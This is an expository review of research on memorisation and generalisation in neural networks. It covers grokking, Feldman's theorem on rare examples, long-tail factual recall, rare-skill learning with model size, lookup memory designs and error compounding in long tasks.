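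In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the common finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every fact in a random set of 45 to 49,920 facts. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a small increase in width made room for many more. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to short training and poorly tuned settings. In their own experiments, they allowed training to repeat each fact up to 40,000 times.

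Existing estimates may well be too low, but this result doesn't mean that models can store more facts with almost no extra parameters. The logarithmic formula covers only the model's width. Each person or place also had its own token, and the table of parameters representing the tokens grew with the dataset. No method can store independent facts in fewer bits than they contain. The models could hold more facts when the facts followed rules, which is more relevant to generalisation. For example, if Ana is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ana, and a model that learns this rule has to store only one of the two facts.

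### When a network moves from stored answers to a rule

Some networks memorise their training examples first and find the general rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this late switch its name. A typical test uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, like hours on a clock. With the seven numbers from 0 to 6, 3 times 4 wraps round to 5, so 5 divided by 3 is 4. A small network trained on some of the possible problems soon answers those correctly but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues, it may eventually get almost all the others right too. Power and colleagues found that networks with fewer training examples took longer to reach this point.

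A network that has memorised its data may therefore still learn a general rule later, but grokking doesn't always happen. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model reached about 98 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction but stayed at 0 per cent on held-out problems, despite prolonged training.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the difference as a race. They measured how many passes through the data a model took to solve unseen division problems. They then trained the same model on random answers containing the same amount of information, to see how long pure memorisation took. Over the range they tested, memorisation time followed a simple formula:

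passes needed to memorise ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

Here f is the amount of information in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity. A dataset that would fill half the capacity (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, while one that would fill a tenth (f = 0.1) takes 37. The same dataset fills less of a larger model's capacity, so larger models memorise it in far fewer passes.

The smallest models learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so they generalised without delay. The largest models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later, a pattern known as grokking. The model size at which memorising the answers and learning the rule took equally long was a good guide to where grokking began, although the actual onset differed from it by a fairly regular amount.

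Running out of capacity can lead a model to learn general patterns, but these results show that it isn't the only cause. Some of Song and Ye's models had more than enough capacity to memorise every answer, yet learned the rule first because it was quicker to find.

More data also favoured learning the rule over memorising. The fitted formulas predicted that with a clock of more than about 168 numbers, no model size would consistently memorise first. The researchers tested clocks of 197 and 199 numbers, and no model size showed a delay in all ten runs. However, the networks were tiny, and one exact rule covered every example. Ordinary text also contains facts that no rule can supply, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model has to memorise.

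### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that memorisation can be necessary for the best accuracy on new cases. Suppose a program is learning to recognise birds, and its training photographs include only one of a shoebill, a large and unusual-looking bird. The argument depends on five premises:

1. The data contain many kinds of case, and a large share of cases belong to rare kinds.
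2. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each kind is.
3. For many kinds, the learner can't predict the correct label until it has seen an example. Nothing about sparrows settles whether a shoebill is a bird.
4. When a kind appears only once in a training set of n examples, the learner can't tell whether its true frequency is about 1/n or far lower.
5. Kinds with frequencies of about 1/n together make up a substantial part of the cases that the learner will meet later.

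If the learner ignores every example that appears once, it avoids memorising some useless oddities but also loses its only evidence about the shoebills to come. Feldman's theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong

τ₁ is roughly the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once, so it measures how often that kind is likely to appear again. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one the learner doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

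The learner may also have to memorise some wrong labels, because a mislabelled example of a rare kind can look just like a useful one. But if the learner has many other examples of the same kind, it can infer the correct label from them, and memorising a wrong label may do harm.

The theorem depends on the third premise. If a rule connects the kinds, a learner can predict the label of a kind it hasn't seen, and the case for memorisation weakens. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to isolated facts and exceptions. It also concerns a program that sorts examples into classes, which is a simpler task than predicting text.

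Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images, and compared networks trained with a particular image to those trained without it. About 32 per cent of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

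They also looked for training images that helped with particular test images. In ImageNet they found 1,462 test images that depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 depended on only one. They retrained the network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, without the most influential images. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which explained nearly all of the overall fall from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent.

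This is strong evidence that memorisation can improve accuracy on new cases, although some of those cases closely resembled training images. The most strongly linked training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. Most of the other pairs showed similar objects in photographs from different sets, which is closer to what the theory describes.

Memorising examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) trained networks to add up the values of three handwritten symbols, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that had memorised the rare symbols could often add two of them together, even though no training example contained both. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay had kept them from memorising. Weight decay had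 helped language models that trained on repeated text, so its value depends on whether the details it removes are useful elsewhere. Networks that processed each symbol separately before combining the results did much better than those that took in all three together.

Language models can likewise put facts they learned by rote to new uses. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight models memorise pairs of names, each linked by a meaningless token. Fine-tuning on a small set of meaningful prompts was then enough for the models to interpret the memorised pairs and use them more generally.

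Learners may also need to memorise less as they see more examples. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, proved that for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner must retain a lot of information about its examples when it has only a few, and less as it gets more. Extra text should likewise reduce the need to memorise a kind of case once there are enough examples to show its pattern. But a larger corpus also brings in new rare kinds of case, so the total need for memorisation may not fall.

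### What survives when researchers remove memorisation

If memorisation supports other abilities, removing it should damage them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply loss rises when the parameters change slightly. A component of the parameters used for one memorised passage has a large effect on that passage but almost none on others, so its average curvature over many passages is low, while a component used for many passages has higher average curvature. The researchers removed low-curvature components from three of the model's layers, without having to specify which passages it should forget.

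Before the edit, the model could recite almost every passage in two sets of memorised text. Afterwards it could recite only 3 per cent of the passages from its training data and 16 per cent of a set of historical quotations. Its other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
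| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning thus depends little on the components that support recitation, at least in the edited layers. The edit impaired factual recall more than reasoning but less than recitation. The model kept most of its knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly reports that factual questions depend more on memorisation than translation and reasoning do.

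The fall in arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160, then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised many sums or has a general method of addition that uses specialised components. Such components would look like memorisation because the model uses them on few other passages.

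The edit also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by about 0.18, far more than Chinchilla's loss would fall with ten times as much data under the scaling law. The removed material was therefore useful for prediction, even though reasoning scores held up without it. The experiment also can't show that the model would have learned to reason without memorising, since the model may have used stored examples to find general patterns and stopped needing them later.

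### When memorising competes with generalising

A memorised example helps a model generalise when it is correct and relevant to other cases, as with the shoebill. It does harm when it is wrong, or when it takes capacity or training time from something more useful. In ordinary pretraining, memorised passages account for little of the improvement in prediction, but memorised facts can account for a good part of the improvement on particular tests.

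Memorising conflicts with learning most clearly when the training data contains false information. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, then removed the components associated with memorisation. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, and the network gave the true label for two-thirds of the mislabelled training images. Apparently, it had already learned enough to classify these images correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden what it had learned.

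A network can learn a rule even when most of its training answers are wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on clock arithmetic with up to 80 per cent of the answers wrong. Networks that learn this kind of addition represent numbers with repeating waves. When the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the network went from answering unseen problems poorly to solving almost all of them. The parts they removed held most of the memorised errors.

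Memorisation can also crowd out learning without lowering scores on problems similar to the training data. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Between the third and tenth passes through the data, its score on similar problems rose from 75.6 to 76.4 per cent, while its average score on six less similar tests fell from 60.2 to 58.1 per cent. It also coped less well when the researchers added a harmless sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together". The differences are small, but a developer who tested the model only on similar problems would have chosen the version that generalised less well.

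Memorisation sometimes has almost no effect on other abilities. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens what a model learns from repeated sequences. As the researchers increased this effect, accuracy rose substantially on test questions the models had seen in training and stayed level on unseen questions in all 30 combinations of model and test. The coverage argument predicts this pattern, but the researchers produced it deliberately, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's progress has the same cause.

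Memorisation can take up computation as well as storage. A model normally uses some of its early layers to recognise fixed phrases and names. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a model that looks these up in a separate table instead. Its score rose by 3.4 points on a test of general knowledge, and by more, 5.0 points, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers' analysis suggests that the table freed the early layers for other work, in effect making the network deeper. Models with too large a table did worse than those that balanced the table with computation, so some of what a model learns is better left to computation.

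Model size and the amount of earlier training can have opposite effects. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied how models infer the properties of one thing from those of similar things. People make this kind of inference when they hear that robins have a certain bone and expect sparrows to have it too, but are much less sure about whales. The researchers invented eight entities, grouped them by shared properties, and mixed statements about them into the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models learned to extend a property of one entity to its closest relative, even though the text never explicitly described the groups.

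Models pretrained on more ordinary text generally made this inference more strongly, which suggests that pretraining made them better at generalising from facts introduced later. Larger models given the same new facts made it more weakly, and the researchers confirmed that larger Pythia models also memorised the facts faster. They suggest that a large model can store each fact before categories become much use. But with only eight entities, categories save very little space. A real corpus describes millions, and storing all their properties separately would take far more space, so larger models may not show the same weakness in ordinary pretraining.

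## Rare facts and rare skills

Feldman's theorem explains why a learner may have to memorise rare cases. When the data have a long tail of such cases, a learner's loss can fall smoothly as training data grow even if it only memorises. This weakens a common argument for scaling, which treats the smooth fall as evidence that models are steadily learning principles.

### A learner that only memorises

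Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed about the simplest learner that can show such a curve. It sees items one at a time, each with a label, and stores every pair. If an item comes up again, the learner repeats the stored label. If the item is new, it makes an error. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the chance that the next item is new:

expected error = sum over all items of p × (1 − p)^n

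Here p is an item's frequency, and (1 − p)^n is the probability that the item has not yet appeared.

Suppose that the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), so a larger a means a thinner tail. After n examples, the learner has probably met most items with frequencies above 1/n and few of those below it, which means that it knows roughly the n^(1/(1+a)) most common items. All the items beyond rank i together have a share of about i^−a. Putting the first expression in place of i in the second gives the learner's error:

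error ≈ constant × n^(−a/(1+a))

When a is 1, the error falls as one over the square root of n. The learner gets about 8.9 per cent of items wrong after 100 examples and 0.89 per cent after 10,000, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times more data. When a is 0.1, the same cut takes a hundred billion times more data.

This is a power law, like the data term in the scaling law for language models. When a is about 0.58, its exponent matches the one Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. Hutter shows that the result depends little on the choice of error measure. In terms of the coverage formula, Hutter's learner has perfect accuracy on covered questions and none on the rest, yet its score keeps rising predictably as its data grow. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not enough to show that a model is learning principles.

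The curve is not evidence of pure memorisation either. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. He adds that nearly the same mathematics would apply if each item were a group of similar cases that the learner treats alike. The items could then be skills, and the learner would generalise within each one. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) notes that kernel regression, which generalises to unseen inputs, can also produce power laws.

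Real text fits Hutter's assumptions fairly well. He found that word frequencies in the first 20,469 words of a book closely followed a power law, and that more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law also fitted the memorising learner's errors reasonably well, until the learner had seen so much of the book that few new words remained. Since the overall curve looks the same whether a model stores items or learns rules, researchers have to examine rare cases directly.

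### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, the best-known early study of rare facts, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about 10 percentage points. The counts overstate the number of useful documents, because only a third of those in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

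People who could consult the relevant text did best on the rarest questions, so the rare questions were probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had raised the model's accuracy.

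The researchers doubted that scaling would solve the problem. Different text collections covered much the same facts, so merging them would add little about the rare ones. The researchers also extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes to estimate how large a model would need to be for competitive accuracy on questions about rare facts. The figure is a quadrillion parameters in the paper's introduction and over a quintillion in its analysis, which are thousands and millions of times the size of BLOOM. Supplying a relevant paragraph with each question worked far better, and models then did best on the rarest facts, as people had done.

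Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that link images with text. For 4,029 concepts, such as animals and kinds of food, they compared each model's performance with the number of training images that showed the concept and had captions naming it. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images, out of 200 million, that most resembled the tests.

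Udandarao and colleagues concluded that these models did not truly generalise to unseen concepts. The models did generalise within each concept, since the test images were new, but they were much less successful at using what they had learned about common concepts to recognise rare ones. This supports the coverage argument for image models from that period, the largest of which had only a few billion parameters.

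Newer language models store far more facts than the early results suggested. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from being able to recall it. To test storage, they gave a model the text before the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the statement. To test recall, they asked four questions without that context. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played its first concert, and two reversed it by asking which band played its first concert at that club.

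Gemini 3 and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without written reasoning, however, the leading models failed to recall roughly 25 to 34 per cent. Rarity had little effect on storage but a large effect on recall, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
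| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The models needed reasoning even though each question concerned a single fact. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had apparently not stored, and some of those correct answers may have been inferences or educated guesses.

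The results for Gemma 3, a family of open models, suggest that scaling helps storage more than recall. The share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23 per cent in the largest, with 27 billion. The share stored but not recallable tended to rise over the same range. Google also trained the larger models on more text, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and data.

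These findings change the interpretation of the earlier work on quiz questions, because a wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't prove that the model failed to memorise it. Bigger models may therefore not be the best remedy. The findings also show a limited kind of generalisation, in which a model uses a fact outside the context where it learned it. The models did well on reworded questions but less well on reversed ones. GPT-5's recall was 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder than the originals in multiple-choice form, so the models had apparently learned the connection but had trouble producing the name.

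Using Wikipedia for such a test favours the models, because developers value it highly as training text and even its least-read pages cover fairly prominent subjects. Models do worse on more obscure subjects. According to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), when Llama 3.1 70B writes short biographies, it is substantially less accurate about obscure and very obscure people than about well-known ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a newer test, whose 1,094 questions come from web text that models have probably seen little of. The paper's reason for using such text is that leading models now largely agree on common facts.

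### Why small models fail to learn rare skills

Recalling a rare fact requires memorisation, but a rare skill usually has a rule that a model could learn. The scaling law implies that a large enough model can reach a loss that a smaller one can't, however much text the smaller one is trained on. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this difference in loss comes from rare and complex tasks. They worked out an explanation in a simple mathematical model, then tested it in language models.

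In the mathematical model, a network has to learn 32 tasks at once. Each task depends on a set of features, and some features matter more than others. The network has room for only a limited number of features, which all the tasks share. The features that reduce average loss most are those with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Huang and colleagues proved that the best network with room for w features keeps the w features with the highest utility. For example, suppose a common task makes up 99 per cent of the data and a rare one 1 per cent, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.0122, and its tenth 0.0099. A network with room for nine features will use them all on the common task and learn nothing about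 the rare one, even though it could easily learn the rare task if trained on that task alone. A network with room for ten will also learn the rare task's strongest feature.

More data in the same proportions would not change this ranking. In the experiments, training the networks ten times longer did not improve them further. Under these assumptions, a small network can be trained on examples of a rare skill indefinitely without learning it.

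The small network fails because, between those examples, training on common tasks overwrites what it has learned about the rare one. It still has features of the common tasks to learn, so their many examples keep producing large adjustments to its parameters. When the rare task returns, the network has to start again. A larger network has already learned nearly everything useful about the common tasks, so their examples produce only weak adjustments, and the rare task's features can build up over several encounters.

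Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then showing many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, small networks briefly learned the rare task each time, then lost it almost completely. Larger networks kept part of what they had learned and improved at the next encounter. Longer gaps reduced learning in networks of every size, but much more in the small ones.

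### Rare skills in language models

To see whether language models behave the same way, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into the ordinary text that the models were very unlikely to encounter elsewhere. Each example consisted of two tokens, from a set of 100 chosen at random, and an answer. In one task, the tokens had a hidden order and the model had to compare their positions. The other task was addition in clock arithmetic.

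Each task had 10,000 possible examples. The researchers put half of them in the training text and kept the other half for testing. Tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples in every batch of training text to one example in every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches included only about 5,000 examples of a task.

Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did. They also did well on the held-out examples, which is the most important result for the debate about memorisation. A model that has only stored that token A comes before token B and B before C has no stored answer for A and C, so it has to place the tokens in a common order to answer correctly. On the clock-arithmetic task, grokking occurred only in larger models that saw the task relatively often.

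The models' internal states support this interpretation. Models that had learned the comparison task represented the tokens' order along a single direction in the first layer. For clock arithmetic, the researchers found the usual repeating waves. These features appeared sooner in larger models and when the task was more frequent, and whether they were present was closely related to accuracy on held-out examples.

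The researchers also varied the interval between examples from 1 to 100 batches while keeping the total number the same. Results were almost identical at short intervals, but longer ones left the model with a higher loss on the task.

Gradients gave more direct evidence of interference. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of text would move the parameters. Huang and colleagues calculated the direction that would most improve the comparison task and measured how closely the gradients from actual training batches matched it, using the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. Their measure is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

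In the model with 1 billion parameters, batches that contained the task had a similarity of 0.08. The contribution of ordinary text was almost exactly zero, so it neither helped nor hindered the model in learning the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, because it kept moving the same neurons by amounts that varied widely between batches. These movements could easily obscure the useful signal that a few examples provided.

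This experiment suggests that better memory can lead to better generalisation, because a model that retains examples for longer can combine them with later ones and find the rule behind them. The coverage argument is right that models need examples of a rare skill, but the larger OLMo models learned more from those examples than just the answers.

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their account fully explains scaling. Larger models can also represent more complicated functions and may learn more from each example. The researchers did not test models above 4 billion parameters, models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, or extremely rare tasks. In the language models, they varied only how often a task appeared, because complexity is hard to define for natural tasks.

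Huang and colleagues used random tokens with a hidden order, which have almost nothing in common with ordinary text, so a model can't get far by transferring what it already knows. A small model might learn an obscure programming language from fewer examples than these results suggest, because it can draw on what it knows of common languages, a kind of transfer they did not test.

### Raising frequency instead of size

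Since utility is frequency multiplied by strength, a developer can make a rare skill learnable by enlarging the model or including more examples of the skill. In the two-task example, a network needed room for ten features before it learned anything about a task that made up 1 per cent of its data. If the developer raises that share to 4 per cent, the task's strongest feature moves from tenth place to fifth, and a network half the size can learn it. More frequent examples also leave less time between them for other text to overwrite what the network has learned.

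Huang and colleagues suggest that increasing a task's frequency may be more efficient than building a larger model. This could explain part of the benefit of carefully chosen training text, and it is a good reason to generate exercises for neglected subjects. But the approach works only for skills the developer has thought of. Task shares must also add up to 100 per cent, so if a thousand rare skills each make up 0.01 per cent of the text, raising them all tenfold would leave no room for anything else. A larger model can improve at many rare skills without the developer having to choose among them.

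The mix of training text may therefore matter as much as the amount. Doubling a corpus without changing its proportions doubles the number of examples of each rare skill. A large model can use the extra examples to learn the skills it has room for, but a small model may only learn and forget the skills below its threshold more times.

### A limit set by the hardest cases

Making several attempts at a problem is another way to deal with difficult cases, provided that something can tell which attempt is correct. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed how the value of extra attempts depends on earlier training. In this mathematical model, a developer fine-tunes only the last layer of a network, and each case has its own level of difficulty, defined as how unpredictable the correct answer is. With a perfect checker, the share of cases that remain unsolved after k attempts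 follows a power law:

share unsolved ≈ constant × k^(−s), where s is the smaller of g(n) and h

The number g(n) rises with the number of training examples, n, while h depends only on how many extremely difficult cases there are. Doubling the number of attempts halves the failures if s is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if s is 2. When h is 2, training can raise s from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Further training can still reduce the constant, so it still helps. Levi advises using computation for training until s is close to h, and then for more attempts.

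Simulations matched the theory, and Levi found similar behaviour on photographs that people label inconsistently and on school mathematics problems. However, the theory covers a much simpler system than a full language model, and few real tasks have a perfect checker. Rare cases are also not necessarily difficult. If a rare bird is easy to identify after a few clear photographs, more data would solve the problem. Levi's limit applies to cases that stay unpredictable however many examples the network has seen. If such cases cause most of the remaining errors, a plateau does not mean that the model has stopped learning rules.

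### Moving rare content into a lookup store

If rare facts and fixed phrases compete with skills for the same parameters, developers can try storing some of them elsewhere. The simplest way is to keep a table of text alongside the model. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) used such a table in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to the same loss as GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. The table records which tokens followed each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints during training and testing, and learns how much weight to give them. The record fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds.

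The table greatly improved predictions of rare passages. The test text includes extracts from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the table's source text and that the model most likely never saw in training. Without hints, a model had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 1 to 3 per cent. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83 to 97 per cent. But most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases.

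Brunborg's result is a practical counterpart to Hutter's model, because looking up stored text was enough to lower the loss greatly. It also shows that loss can mislead when used to compare different kinds of systems, since two models can both reach GPT-2's loss even if one has learned much less and relies on a table for the rest. The contest measures only loss and training time, so we can't tell from the record how well the faster model does at anything else.

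In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) put rare knowledge in separate parameters instead of a table of text. They divided 3.2 billion documents into 16 broad topics, then split each topic into 16 narrower ones, and so on for four levels. Each topic has its own block of memory parameters. The model loads only the blocks relevant to the current text, and training updates only those blocks and the main network.

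The design addresses the forgetting that Huang and colleagues describe, because a block about chemistry learns mainly from documents about chemistry and is not overwritten by millions of pages about sport and cooking. Pouransari and colleagues tested whether models knew the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. On the fifth of elements that appeared least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17 per cent. With memory blocks that added about 10 per cent to the parameters in use, it scored 83 per cent. That group contains only about 24 elements, but the method also helped on broader tests. Memory blocks raised the score of a model with 160 million parameters from 34.1 to 40.3 per cent on tests of specific knowledge, almost level with an ordinary model of 410 million.

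*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes DeepSeek's design, which works with fixed phrases more than with whole subjects. At each position, the system uses the last two or three tokens to look up entries in a large table of learned numbers. The network then compares these entries with the wider context and reduces their influence if they don't fit, perhaps because a name has two meanings.

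With the lookup table, the network's early layers don't have to recognise phrases. In one earlier analysis of a language model without such a table, the first layers represented the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a country, later ones as part of a royal title, and only the sixth as a particular person. The fifth layer of DeepSeek's test model, which had the table, was most similar to around the twelfth layer of a comparable model without it.

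To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the table 5.7 billion parameters taken from other parts of a 27-billion-parameter model, so both versions were the same size. Both also used the same amount of computation per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The version with the table was also better with long documents. When the researchers matched the two versions for pretraining loss, it scored 97.0 per cent on finding several pieces of information in a long text, against 84.2 per cent for the other. They attribute this to the network's attention mechanism, which relates distant parts of a text and had less processing to do on neighbouring words.

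The table improved recall of rare facts surprisingly little. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4 per cent, a far smaller gain than on reasoning tasks. A table indexed by two or three tokens works well for identifying a name, but finding a fact about that person may require the whole sentence.

The loss kept falling along a power law as the table grew, up to about 13 billion extra parameters, with no extra computation per token. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the model did best with about 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that it doesn't use for every token in the table.

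Other developers have adopted lookup memory. *Lngram* (2026) reports that it also improved models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 35 billion tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has included it in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar system in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

On Huang and colleagues' account, these designs could also help with rare skills. If a table handles common phrases, training on ordinary text should change the rest of the network less, and so overwrite less of what it has learned from a few unusual examples. Researchers could test this by adding the hidden-order task to the training text of two models of equal size, one with a lookup table and one without, and finding how often the task must appear before each model learns to answer held-out examples.

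## Long tasks

Lacking a rare skill matters most in long tasks, which researchers call long-horizon tasks, because one failure can spoil everything that depends on it. Tracing a fault through a large program, for example, can take hundreds of steps, each relying on earlier ones. Loss and scores on short questions average over small units of work, so they are a poor guide to how far a model will get through a long task.

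### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that any error is fatal. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H. The number of steps that it completes half the time, its 50 per cent horizon, is:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
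|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score but makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the horizon can therefore grow exponentially while scores on single-step tests seem to level off. As the horizon doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the accuracy required per step rises from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98.

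The growth lasts only as long as the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove. If accuracy stopped improving at 99.5 per cent, the horizon would stay at 138 steps.

In 2023 this arithmetic was better known as an argument against language models, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun used it in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The same year, *Faith and Fate*, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, presented an early experimental version of the coverage argument, based on tests of multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied 59 per cent of pairs of three-digit numbers correctly, but almost no pairs of five-digit numbers. GPT-3, after fine-tuning on a large set of multiplications, did very well on numbers of the sizes in that set and failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded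 that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method, and that errors in the fragments compounded.

### Carrying out a known plan

A model can fail at a long task because it doesn't know what to do, or because it knows but makes a mistake in doing it. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the second possibility. They supplied all the knowledge each model needed in a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. They supplied the plan by giving the model one word at every turn, so it only had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

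The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. If the error rate had been constant, that result would imply an accuracy of about 95 per cent per step. Accuracy on the first step was well above that, so it must have fallen as the task went on.

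Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, although they had no advantage in knowledge and almost none on a single step. The gains from size did not appear to shrink as models grew, but Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family. They also checked whether larger models might do better simply because they contain more redundant circuits. Taking a majority vote among several answers from one model, which should mimic that redundancy, improved results only slightly.

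To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and it kept falling as more were inserted. Scale largely fixed the problem with length, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors. But even these models made more errors after reading wrong answers.

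A good predictor of text should behave this way. A page of sums with many mistakes is likely to contain more, so a model trained to continue documents should continue that page with more mistakes. In this case better prediction leads to worse work, so lower loss is not a direct measure of usefulness.

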